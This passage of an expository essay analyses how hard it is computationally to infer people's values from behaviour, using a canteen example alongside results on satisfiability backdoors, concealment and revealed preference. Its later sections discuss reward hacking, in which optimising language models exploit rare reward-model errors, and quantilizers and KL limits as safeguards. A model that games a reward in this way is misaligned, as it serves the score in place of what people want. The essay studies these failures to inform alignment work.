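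Daniely and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks can be hard to learn if the inputs are mostly ones with a few zeros, even after random changes to both the inputs and the weights. They cite a 2022 result by Chen and others that networks with some fixed number of layers can be hard to learn even for an observer who chooses the inputs, if the learning with errors problem is hard. The paired dishes that make noisy parity easy to learn would not work on such a network.

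### Which of these features people share

Human behaviour shares some features with these problems. People differ in many ways, they make mistakes, and most pairs of people never meet, so evidence about who resembles whom is sparse. For these reasons, social scientists use block models to study real communities.

But several of the gaps depend on having too little data for the number of unknowns. Wein notes that these gaps tend to disappear in the classical setting of statistics, where the number of unknowns stays fixed as data accumulate. The number of concerns a customer has also stays fixed over more lunches, so an observer with 70 links per customer can wait until there are more than 100, and one with 50,000 verdicts on three-reason courses can wait for a few million. The general version of noisy parity and the three-layer networks, however, are hard with any amount of data.

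The hidden-groups problem is also hard partly because the observer discards useful information. In the second population in the table, the list of agreements is no use for working out anyone's group. But thrifty customers buy soup or noodles three-quarters of the time, and gourmets buy curry or steak three-quarters of the time, so an observer who sees one lunch per customer can put 75% of them in the right group without using the list.

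Parity is an odd model of taste because every concern can reverse the effect of all the others. A customer who cares about price usually finds a cheaper dish more appealing, whatever its other features. This creates a statistical pattern, like the one in the set meals, that an observer can find by counting.

Real agreements aren't independent coin tosses either, but that doesn't always matter much. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (2025) studies a hidden circle when an adversary arranges the links among everyone outside it. A fast method still works for circles of about √(n log n) people, or roughly 3,700 in a million, ignoring constants. It returns a list of about 270 candidates, because the adversary can create decoys. The difference can be much larger for satisfiability. Programs routinely solve industrial formulas far bigger than the random ones they fail on, because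 the industrial formulas have structure that random ones lack.

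## The argument that real people and environments are easy cases

Human behaviour may be more like an industrial formula than a random one. People guess each other's goals within seconds, using brains that can't do long calculations. Their behaviour has regularities that a method could exploit, their minds are too limited for elaborate planning, and nobody designed those minds to be hard to read. If these observations are enough, the intractable customers described so far are only theorists' constructions, and an observer of real people will almost never meet one. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but researchers have defended most of its parts.

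### How quickly people read each other

Brains are finite, so people can have only those mental abilities that a brain can exercise in a realistic amount of time. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) uses this claim to narrow down theories of the mind. If a theory implies that people solve an NP-hard problem whenever they work out why someone is reaching for a door handle, the theory must be wrong about something. However people infer what others want, their method must be feasible in the cases they meet.

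Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strict version, every mental ability corresponds to a problem that a program can solve in polynomial time. In the looser version, the running time may grow exponentially with some feature of the input, as long as that feature is small in practice. They prefer the looser version because an NP-hard theory may be right about how people think but too general, covering some cases that people can't handle.

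Their own example is reasoning about beliefs, as in "Ayla thinks that Murat believes in unicorns". They prove that one model of this reasoning is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains NP. The problem stays intractable even when the chains of beliefs about beliefs are short, although many researchers had suspected that long chains cause the difficulty. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes a case of social reasoning in which the tasks people find harder are not the ones with higher computational complexity. How easy a task feels to people is therefore an unreliable guide to how easy it is to compute.

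People may also be solving a smaller problem than value inference. Someone who sees a customer carry a tray towards the soup counter can tell at once that the customer wants soup, but not whether the reason is thrift, habit or a sore tooth. In typical experiments on goal inference, people watch a figure move through a simple maze and judge which of a few places it is heading for. The usual models start with a short, fixed list of goals and don't explain how people come up with that list.

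When people infer each other's values, they can also ask what they themselves would want in the same position. This gives them a planner (a model of how values lead to actions) and a rough idea of which values are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't get either from behaviour alone. An observer with a different kind of mind would need another source for both. Even between people, this method works less well on someone with unusual tastes.

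Finally, quick guesses look more accurate than they are if nobody checks them. In 1974, the management scholar Jerry Harvey described how four members of a family drove 53 miles through the Texas heat to eat at a cafeteria in Abilene, each having agreed because the others seemed to want to go. None of them had wanted to, and they found this out only because one of them complained afterwards. People get constant feedback on their predictions of behavior, since the customer either buys the soup or doesn't, but much less on their beliefs about what others value. The speed of their guesses is therefore better evidence that predicting behavior is easy than that recovering values is easy.

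### Small parameters

The looser version of the thesis relies on a precise notion of structure. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time

f(k) × n^c

where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and k measures some other feature of the input. f may grow exponentially or even faster, but large inputs are still manageable when k is small.

Finding the mistakes in a shopping record is an example, provided that every contradiction is between two purchases. Suppose 15 of a customer's 400 purchases are mistakes. There are about 6 × 10^26 ways to choose 15 purchases to discard. But at least one purchase in any contradictory pair has to go, so the observer can pick a pair and try discarding each purchase separately. Repeating this with another pair in each case gives at most 2^15, or 32,768, cases after 15 rounds. If the record had 4,000 purchases and still only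 15 mistakes, the maximum would be the same.

Van de Pol and colleagues give the example of the travelling salesman problem. If all the addresses lie on a circle, the shortest round trip follows the circle. If a few lie inside it, the problem is still fairly easy, because the difficulty depends mainly on how many addresses are inside.

Mark Blokpoel and others looked for similar features in goal inference in 2013. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) summarises the results, which concern a Bayesian model that is intractable in general. In this model, a person has several goals, each with a set of possible values. For instance, whether the customer cares about spice is a goal with two possible values.

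| What is small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Number of observed actions, options per action, number of goals | Not in general |
| Number of observed actions, options per action, possible values per goal | Not in general |
| Number of goals, possible values per goal | Yes |
| Doubt about the best answer, possible values per goal | Yes |

The canteen's set meal belongs in the second row because the observer sees one action with two options, buying or not buying, but there are a hundred goals, each with two possible values. With ten goals, it would belong in the third row.

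The fourth row is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose exactly one of the 2^100 value functions would lead a customer to buy a particular set meal. The purchase then leaves no doubt about the customer's values, but finding them may still be infeasible. Low doubt helps only if the combination of values and actions was likely before the observer saw anything. The observer can then ignore unlikely combinations and consider only a few, since at most ten can each have a probability of a tenth or more.

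Whether daily life meets these conditions is an empirical question. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) treat it as one in their work on communication. They consider any feature of a situation that would make the task tractable a candidate explanation of how people do it so fast.

Zeppi and Blokpoel consider whether culture could supply the features that make inference tractable. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki has argued that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike, and so easier to interpret. Some cultural mechanisms would help in the model. Habits may limit how many goals a person pursues at once, and norms may make it clearer which goal an action serves. Rituals may limit how many actions there are to observe, but this is not known to help. More importantly, every known tractability result requires each goal to have few possible values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel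 found no cultural mechanism that ensures this. People could share nearly all their possible intentions and still have an enormous number of them. Picking out the few that matter in a given situation is another notoriously difficult problem.

Someone choosing lunch is probably weighing only a few goals, so these results make it plausible that everyday goal inference is easy. A helper who has to know what a person cares about over a lifetime can't assume that there are only ten things, but could still learn them a few at a time if different occasions involve different concerns.

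### Backdoors

Structure can also make a problem with many unknowns easy. One example is a small set meal in which each course can appeal for three reasons.

| Course | Appeals to a customer who… |
|---|---|
| Soup | cares about price, or doesn't care about spice, or cares about animal welfare |
| Noodles | doesn't care about price, or cares about spice, or cares about salt |
| Curry | cares about price, or cares about animal welfare, or doesn't care about salt |
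| Pudding | doesn't care about price, or doesn't care about animal welfare, or doesn't care about salt |

Suppose the observer guesses that the customer cares about price. The soup and the curry then appeal automatically, and the noodles and the pudding each have two possible reasons left to appeal. If the observer guesses the opposite, the noodles and the pudding appeal automatically, and the soup and the curry each have two reasons left. The rest is easy either way, because when a course has only two possible reasons, ruling out one forces the other. For example, if the customer cares about price and salt, the pudding appeals only if they don't care about animal welfare. A program can follow these consequences until they run out or contradict each other, without having to try many combinations of guesses.

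Price is a backdoor in this meal. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, let a fast method handle the rest of the problem. If a formula has 10,000 variables and a backdoor of 12, a program given the backdoor has to solve at most 2^12, or 4,096, easy problems. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman, who introduced the idea in 2003, found that a formula from logistics planning with nearly 7,000 variables had a backdoor of just 12. Programs aren't given the backdoor in advance, but they often restart and try different variables first, so they have many chances to find a small one.

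People may have backdoors too. Once an observer knows a customer's income, religion and health, many other questions about what the customer wants for lunch have obvious answers. But nobody seems to have measured how large these backdoors are in any problem of inferring real people's values. The comparison with industry is also imperfect, because engineers build circuits and schedules out of separate parts so that they can understand them, which probably helps the programs too, and people weren't designed to be understood.

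### Why physical data suit simple learners

In 2016, the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and the mathematician David Rolnick offered a more general reason to expect structure. A black-and-white picture with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can take 256^1,000,000 forms, yet fairly small neural networks can classify photographs. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued that this is possible because the pictures come from a physical world with unusually simple laws.

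In many physical systems, the probability of a state depends on its energy, which is usually a polynomial of low degree, so each term multiplies only a few quantities together. Most interactions are local, and the laws are the same in different places. Complicated things also tend to arise through a series of simple steps.

Suppose a dish has 100 features, each present or absent. An arbitrary rule for how appealing the dish is would need 2^100 numbers, one for each combination. If only single features and pairs of features matter, 5,051 numbers are enough. If the features also form a line and each interacts only with its neighbours, 200 are enough. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick showed that a network can multiply two numbers, as accurately as desired, with four artificial neurons, so a small network can compute a rule that uses only single features and pairs.

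The argument explains why small networks can represent many natural patterns, but it doesn't show that the causes behind those patterns are easy to find. In a magnet-like system where every pair of particles has its own random interaction, the energy formula has degree two, but finding the lowest-energy state is NP-hard. A computer running a cipher also consists of parts that obey simple, local laws, but that doesn't make the cipher's key easy to recover.

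### Minds that are cheap to run

A customer with thirty seconds to choose lunch can't do a calculation that takes a century. Several theories of the mind are based on such limits. In resource rationality, people use their limited brainpower well. In the adaptive toolbox theory, they rely on simple rules of thumb that suit their surroundings. In a third theory, the whole mind is divided into specialised modules, each of which ignores most of the available information.

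Theories like these do help an observer search for an account of the customer's behaviour. If the planner is fast, the observer can check any proposed account quickly. There may also be few possible planners. For example, if the customer looks at only two of a meal's 20 features, there are just 190 pairs to consider.

But a process that is easy to run may be hard to invert, as one-way functions are by definition. A more ordinary example is narrowing down a menu by one criterion after another. This takes very little thought, but Demuynck proved that it can be hard to detect from a record of choices.

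The reverse is also possible. Choosing the best combination of dishes within a budget is NP-hard, so a perfectly rational customer might need an enormous amount of time to order. But an observer can use the revealed preference test to check quickly whether some stable preferences explain all the customer's purchases. Limits on how long people think therefore don't determine how long it takes to work out what they want.

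Van Rooij and colleagues point out that the tractable cognition thesis applies to the mind under study, not to the scientists who study it. According to *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij have shown that inferring the mental processes behind behaviour remains hard even with complete data and no errors. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify the customer's planner first and the values afterwards, though such worst-case proofs don't establish whether the inference is hard for typical minds.

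Defenders of these theories also have to explain where good shortcuts come from, and they usually credit evolution. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. They define evolution's problem as finding a mind of a certain type whose choices are good enough on average, given a set of situations, the available actions and how good each action would be in each situation. They prove that this is NP-hard for all three types of mind, even though those minds take little computation to run. The problem is easy for a mind that searches through every action for the best one, because one short program works in any environment, but that mind takes a lot of computation to run.

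Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present people with tasks they can solve, but they say this is not yet an explanation. Their theorem is about the worst case, whereas evolved shortcuts had to work only in the environments that actually occurred. The theorem still raises the possibility that people's shortcuts are the result of a search much longer than any observer could repeat.

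### How long evolution had

Nobody designed people to be hard to understand. Impagliazzo writes that real life is presumably "not so adversarial" that it would solve intractable problems just to make trouble for us. But in Heuristica, a hypothetical world where NP problems are easy on average, the time needed to solve a problem may be polynomial only in a combination of its size, the time it took to devise and the rarity of problems at least as hard. Evolution took about four billion years to produce people, so a solving time that is polynomial in that span may be far too long.

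Computational depth makes the worry precise. Suppose we write programs by tossing coins and keep only those that print a complete description of a particular person. Hirahara and Nanashima explain that for a person of depth 60, only about one in 2^60 of these programs finishes within the time limit. In Heuristica, a single method solves any NP problem, but its running time grows exponentially with the depth of the input.

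Fast processes rarely produce deep objects, but the theorem guarantees this only if the time limit is longer than the process takes. Suppose simulating evolution takes 10^40 steps. The observer must then set the limit above 10^40 steps, and the method for predicting people also takes at least that many. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 300 trillion years to run it. With a shorter limit, the theorem doesn't rule out that everyone is deep.

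A good reply is that depth measures how hard it is to generate something from scratch, and an observer doesn't have to generate people from scratch. Anyone can copy the human genome's roughly six billion bits in moments, however long evolution took to produce them. The same goes for much of culture. People can learn a language without working out how it developed. Most of what evolution and culture produced is common to very many people, so an observer could learn it once and use it to understand each new person. Hirahara and Nanashima note that their learner can use such prior knowledge, although they describe the reduction in running time as mild.

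The remaining differences between one person and another develop over decades instead of billions of years. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a thirty-year-old's brain has performed about 10^24. Large computing centres can run that many steps, but they still can't run a method that takes the square of that number, 10^48. Evolution's long history is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, but the theorems don't guarantee that predicting an ordinary person is feasible in practice.

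### Values that an efficient process could generate

In an online discussion among AI alignment researchers, one participant proposed building this kind of limit into the problem by considering only value functions that an efficient process can generate in a usable form. The process produces a situation, receives a proposed act, and then estimates how good the act is.

Designers could use such processes to train a machine. They would generate a value function, a person who pursues it imperfectly and a record of what the person does. They would then show the machine the record and score its proposed acts by the value function they had generated. If the training succeeded, the machine would infer these people's values as well as any fast method could.

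Another participant objected that the machine must not be able to tell the simulated people from real ones. Suppose the machine can check a completed Sudoku but can't solve one. It would notice that real people solve Sudokus and simulated ones don't. The first participant replied that a simulation could cheat by starting with the solution and building the puzzle around it. But this may not work for every skill. For example, random logical formulas built by keeping only the clauses that a chosen solution satisfies can look different from ordinary random formulas.

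The first participant then questioned whether anyone could recognise a person who solves ordinary random formulas, since some have no solution. The objector suggested testing the person on batches of formulas. If each formula has a solution with probability 2/3, a batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains at least 500 solvable ones, so the test can be to solve 500.

The proposal also excludes some values that a person could plausibly hold. The objector imagined someone who would be very unhappy if a picture contained a secret message. A well-hidden message looks like random noise, so a helper could know this and still be unable to tell which pictures to avoid, and no efficient process could score the helper's pictures correctly. Most human wishes are probably easier to check. But restricting the problem to values that are easy to generate and check assumes much of the conclusion that real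 cases are easy.

### People who hide what they want

Evolution does sometimes favour creatures that are hard to predict. A hare chased by a dog zigzags unpredictably to avoid being caught. But although its next turn is hard to guess, its goal of escaping is obvious. People often do the opposite, behaving quite predictably while hiding what they want. Those cases are difficult for an observer because someone has deliberately made them so.

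Bargaining gives people a strong reason to hide their preferences. Suppose a canteen owner plans to raise the price of steak for anyone who seems to be a gourmet. A gourmet who learns of this could buy each meal exactly as often as a thrifty customer does. Both kinds of customer would then be equally likely to produce any given purchase record, so neither more data nor a faster computer would help the owner tell them apart.

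With the values in the original table, an honest gourmet gets an average of 1.25 from each lunch, while one who hides their taste by imitating a thrifty customer gets 0.375. Pretending is worthwhile only if the higher price would hurt the gourmet more than the worse lunches. Observers should therefore expect more concealment when people would lose a lot by revealing their preferences or give up little by hiding them.

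Voters often lose little by misrepresenting their preferences, because a single ballot rarely changes the result. For example, a voter whose favourite has no chance may vote for the less objectionable of the two leading candidates. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. Under some rules, working out which false ballot would help is NP-hard. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that this difficulty could protect elections from tactical voting.

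The protection turned out to be weak on average. Later theorists proved that if voters rank the candidates at random, and the voting rule isn't close to a dictatorship, a random false ballot from a random voter helps that voter with a probability that shrinks only polynomially as the election grows. A program can therefore find useful lies by trial and error in a typical random election. Here ease on average makes values harder to infer, because the easy problem is finding a lie that helps the voter.

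Lying is easier in a survey, since the respondent only has to tick a different box. Researchers sometimes respond by helping people hide their true answers. In one version of a method that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says yes if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the people who tossed tails. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of the whole group would truthfully say yes. The researcher learns what the group thinks but can't be sure whether any one person who said yes was answering truthfully, however much computing power is available.

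In all these cases, people hide their values by keeping information out of the record. Someone could also leave the information in and try to make it infeasible to extract. If one-way functions do not exist, this is very difficult. Hirahara and Nanashima prove this kind of result for Bloom filters, which are compact summaries of a list that occasionally report that an item is on the list when it isn't. An attacker wants to find such an item. Without one-way functions, one fast attack works against every filter program that a fast process could produce, even if the designer keeps the program secret. The only exceptions are filters that save hardly any space. To be safe, the designer would have to spend super-polynomially more time than the attacker. By analogy, a person in such a world couldn't rely on a secret, peculiar way of choosing to hide their values.

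If one-way functions exist, a customer could use a cipher on a phone to pick lunch. But if the picks don't depend on the customer's tastes, the lunches will be worse on average. A thrifty customer who gets each of the four meals equally often averages 0.75 per lunch instead of 1.25.

Encrypting the order is much better, because the customer still gets the meal they want. Anyone who buys lunch through a website with ordinary encryption already does this. An eavesdropper may record the encrypted message and the public information exchanged beforehand. Together these determine exactly what the customer ordered, but the eavesdropper has no feasible way to work it out. The canteen has the key and can read the order easily. Real people therefore produce hard instances like this every day, but only for observers without the key.

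## Why ease on most cases may not be enough

Suppose a fast method infers people's values correctly in all but a small fraction of cases. For a service that recommends lunches to typical customers, that is probably good enough. If the method misreads one customer in a hundred, and acting on the wrong values costs that customer at most 2 points of value per lunch, the average loss is at most 0.02 points. (The average can hide unfairness, because the same unusual people may get bad lunches every day.)

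This calculation assumes that the service keeps encountering the kinds of case on which the method works. A system that optimises the inferred values may encounter other kinds, because it searches for whatever scores highest, and that may be a mistake, like the train crash in the example by Cross and colleagues.

### Picking the best of ten million

Suppose a canteen's computer invents new dishes and scores each one from 0 to 1, using a value function inferred from customers' behaviour. The score is right for all but one dish in a million. These exceptions are the only dishes that score a perfect 1, but their true value is 0 because customers would hate them. If the computer serves dishes at random, it makes a mistake once in a million meals on average. But if it invents ten million dishes and serves the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly serve an exception, because there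 will be about ten among them.

| Dishes compared | Chance that at least one has a mistaken score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The example assumes the worst kind of mistake. If the mistaken scores were all too low, the computer would only miss a few good dishes. If they were spread out like the correct scores, the winning dish would be no more likely than any other to have a mistaken score.

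The same problem arises when a language model writes N answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model estimates how good an answer is, often after training on people's preferences. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the reward model's average squared error, ε², over the answers the language model usually gives. They prove that the loss from picking the top answer can grow roughly in proportion to √(Nε²).

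For example, suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 0.1 and scores the rest correctly. Then ε² is 0.000001. But a batch of N = 10,000 answers has a 63% chance of containing an overrated one, and √(Nε²) is 0.1, the size of the error. When Huang and colleagues tried this kind of selection on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first as N increased, then fell.

Optimisation can also make hard cases more common. Suppose a system favours each situation in proportion to e^(λ × score), where λ measures how strongly it optimises. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows that the share of hard cases rises with λ as long as they tend to score higher than the others. If 1% of situations are hard and score 1, while the rest score 0, the hard ones make up 60% when λ is 5 and over 99% when λ is 10.

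### Methods that say "don't know"

If the canteen's method had returned "don't know" for the ten exceptions, the computer could have discarded them and picked the best of the other 9,999,990 dishes. Unlike heuristic methods, errorless methods flag their failures this way.

An errorless method still protects against wrong answers if optimisation changes which cases come up, because the distribution of inputs affects only how often the method returns "don't know". A heuristic method's guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the stated distribution.

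In theory, the user of a heuristic method can compensate by choosing a lower failure rate δ, since the running time grows only polynomially in 1/δ. If δ is one in ten billion, the chance of any mistake among ten million random candidates is at most one in a thousand. But an optimiser that alters a dish step by step, keeping every change that raises the score, may reach dishes that random sampling would almost never produce. No δ with a feasible running time would protect against mistakes on those dishes.

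Abstaining has drawbacks too. The helper needs a safe default, such as serving soup, and a doctor with an unconscious patient may not have one. The best outcomes may also be so unusual that the method can't evaluate them. Finally, an errorless method avoids errors only on the mathematical problem it is given. If that problem is based on the false assumption that no customer is perverse, the method can solve it correctly and still give the wrong values without a warning.

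Gaikwad points out that flags can also show where to ask people more questions. That helps only if the answers are informative, and a perverse customer's answers may not be.

Some heuristic methods are easy to turn into errorless ones. If the customer's order form shows the product of two primes, an observer can multiply the proposed primes and say "don't know" if the result doesn't match the form. But if a method wrongly reports that a record of behaviour has no short account, nobody knows a quick, general way to catch the mistake.

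Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, prove that errorless and heuristic methods are equally powerful on average for problems in which every yes and every no has exactly one quickly checkable proof. The question is still open for NP, and they link it to whether a program can test an untrusted method's answer by running the same method on other inputs. Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, construct an oracle that makes NP easy on average for heuristic methods but hard for errorless ones, so a proof that the two are equivalent would need techniques that do not relativize.

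Being right about most cases can be much easier than also knowing which cases are the exceptions. In *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, Liu and Pass (2023) study a variant of their earlier problem about the shortest program that prints a string. In this variant, a program's length includes the logarithm of its running time. Like the original, the problem is hard on average for heuristic methods exactly when one-way functions exist. It is hard on average for errorless methods exactly when some problem solvable in exponential time has no fast randomised method, which theorists consider a much safer assumption. So if one-way functions do not exist, a fast method could be right about nearly every string, but almost certainly no fast method could reliably flag the exceptions.

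### Agreeing on many objectives

Rare cases also cause trouble when people can tell a helper directly what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies N agents, some human and some AI, who try to agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world, and the agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages about the value they expect each objective to have, and after each message the listeners rule out any state in which the speaker would have sent a different message. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

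The assumptions are generous. The agents are honest and perfectly rational, they have unlimited computing power, and their messages arrive without errors. Even so, Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε)

With ten agents, 100 objectives and an ε of 1/1,000, the bound is about 100,000 bits, ignoring constants. A phone can send that in a fraction of a second. The bound is prohibitive only if M or N is enormous. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore requires people to have an enormous number of values that they must settle separately. A customer with a hundred possible concerns has 2^100 possible value functions, but could identify the right one by honestly answering a hundred yes-or-no questions.

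For one class of protocols, in which each message can shift beliefs only gradually, Nayebi proves a stronger bound:

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))

Here D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. D can be extremely large, since it doubles with each yes-or-no feature of the world. But the bound holds for specially constructed objectives and beliefs, and real ones may have structure that lets people communicate much less.

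Another of Nayebi's results is about agents with limited computing power who learn each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only by a small amount ν, the agents may need at least about 1/ν samples. For example, if they disagree about a state that comes up once in a million samples, 10,000 samples will miss it 99% of the time. Nayebi infers that samples systematically under-cover rare states with high losses, and that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". (Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that people didn't intend.)

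The theorem supports the point about coverage, but inevitability follows only if we also assume that something seeks out the rare states, as the canteen's optimiser does. Nayebi's criterion for agreement wouldn't prevent this, because agents can meet it while disagreeing in cases with a total probability of δ, and the outcome the optimiser ranks highest may be one of those cases.

These lower bounds count messages and samples, not computing steps. They would hold even if P = NP, and they don't show that inferring values from a record the observer already has takes a long time. Nayebi also calculates running times for agents with limited computing power, and in one example the number of steps far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. But that figure is an upper bound for a particular protocol, and another protocol might be much faster.

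### A claimed trilemma

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no system using this method can at once represent a diverse population, withstand manipulation and changing conditions, and run in polynomial time. According to them, achieving the first two for the whole world takes at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

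The paper does not prove this, although its abstract says it does. It labels the main claim an "informal trilemma statement", gives the bounds without deriving them, and states that its "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning.

The argument also switches from an average-case problem to a worst-case one. The paper defines a system as robust if it does acceptably well with probability 1 − δ when disturbances occur at random. But when Sahoo and colleagues argue that robustness is intractable, they require the system to do as well as possible under the worst disturbance, and say that finding this disturbance is NP-hard in general.

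They also say that the number of samples must grow with the population. Yet they define representativeness by how accurately the system estimates the average value people place on its behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pollster can usually estimate an average to within 0.01 by asking about 10,000 randomly chosen people, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The trilemma is therefore a conjecture, though it may still describe a real tension, since developers can get cheaper and more consistent feedback from a small group of similar people.

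### Limiting optimisation

If optimisation turns rare mistakes into common ones, designers can limit how strongly a system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from an AI safety research institute, introduced one way to do this, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of ordinary outcomes. In the canteen, it might pick from the top 10,000 of the ten million dishes. Ten of those 10,000 have mistaken scores, so it serves a bad dish about one time in 1,000 instead of nearly always.

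Picking from the top fraction q makes any outcome at most 1/q times as common as before, so a low enough failure rate stays low. The same is true under Levin's domination condition.

The drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely does anything extraordinary. If many dishes are nearly as good as the best one, the canteen loses little. But if only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1% of plans will choose it with a probability of at most one in a million.

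Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Their method limits how far the choice of answers departs from the usual one, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. But if the best policy chooses among answers that the language model gives only once in 10,000 times, and ε² is one in a million, every method that relies on the same reward model loses at least 0.025 in some cases compared with that policy.

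Many developers use a softer limit, penalising a language model for departing from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence between its new and original distributions of answers. Suppose the original model gives a useless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 1,000. A model that gives it 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, but its KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 13.8 if it always gave that answer.

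In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if extreme errors in the score are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero and the answers become no more useful. Penalizing KL divergence works if extreme errors are rarer and errors are unrelated to true quality. The reward models they tested seemed to have few extreme errors, but they think the errors probably depend on quality.

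Designers could also stop optimising early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a rule that stops as soon as further optimisation would reduce at least one of the value functions that might be the true one. Most of the others would still have increased, so the rule may give up real value to avoid a loss that would never have happened.

Another reply is to repeat the inference as situations change. Suppose each round of optimisation makes no outcome more than 100 times as common, and the observer then collects new records and corrects the value function. After three rounds, an outcome that used to occur once in a million times can become common, but the observer has had two chances to correct mistakes. Some evidence suggests that skipping these corrections is risky. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies failures that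 occur when researchers reuse a learned reward function to train a new agent from scratch.

Repeated inference is slow, because people have to spend long enough in each new situation to leave a useful record. It also works only if they can recover from the mistakes made in the meantime. The new cases may also take longer to solve than the old ones, since even in Heuristica the time needed might grow with the time the optimiser spent finding the new situations. If NP is hard on average, no known theorem guarantees that the new cases would be as easy as the old ones.

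## Measurements on human behaviour and the tests still needed

Researchers have timed or scored parts of value inference on shoppers, people playing small computer games, and simulated people. Most of these studies use problems of a single size, so they show what is feasible at that size but not how difficulty grows with problem size.

### Finding the mistakes in real shopping records

The best timings are for the explanation task. Computing the Houtman-Maks index, the size of the largest consistent set of purchases, is NP-hard in the worst case. In 2007 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues tried to compute it for 93 people who had each made 50 investment choices in a laboratory, but couldn't find the answer for six of them. In *Consistent Subsets* (2014), Heufer and Hjertstrand computed it for all 93 with general-purpose optimisation software, taking 1.42 seconds on average and at most 3.3 seconds.

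The software has to select which choices to keep. It first allows fractions, such as keeping half of a choice, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives an upper limit on the true answer. It then fixes some choices as kept or discarded, computes a new limit, and abandons any line of search whose limit is no better than the best answer so far. This saves a lot of time, since trying every possible selection from 50 choices at a billion per second would take about 13 days.

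But each of those choices was between two assets, and a polynomial-time method exists for two goods. The laboratory records therefore aren't instances of the NP-hard version of the problem.

Household records cover more goods but have fewer observations. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) uses the grocery purchases of 494 American households, covering 375 goods, and finds that 396 of the households contradict themselves. Economists usually combine each month's purchases into one basket, which leaves 26 baskets per household. A computer can try all 67 million ways to choose which baskets to keep, so fast results on these records don't show that the problem stays easy for longer ones.

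Most contradictions involve only two or three baskets, according to *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*. Short contradictions help programs like the one Dean and Martin describe in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, which lists every circle of contradictory preferences, then looks for the fewest purchases that must be discarded to break them all. The canteen customer's four-week record has three circles, and week 2 is in each of them, so discarding week 2 is enough. Listing the circles takes time roughly proportional to their number, which can grow exponentially with the length of the record. Dean and Martin say that existing software solves the second step quickly and exactly for many data sets. However, Mononen, in *Computing and comparing measures of rationality*, writes that many measures of this kind are so demanding to compute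 that few researchers use them.

A related problem is sorting many shoppers into groups with compatible preferences. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) does this for 480 of the American households. Almost any two of them are compatible, but larger groups often aren't. Five hundred random runs of the sorting method took less than twenty minutes on a server with 64 processor cores. This is encouraging, but again the result is for only one size of data.

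A quick explanation may also fail to capture anyone's values. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025) compared 1,055 Chinese shoppers' purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months with 22 investment choices they made in an experiment. The average score on Afriat's index, which is 1 for someone whose choices never contradict each other, was 0.95 in the supermarket and 0.94 in the experiment. But people's scores in the two settings were not correlated, so someone who was consistent in one was no more likely than anyone else to be consistent in the other.

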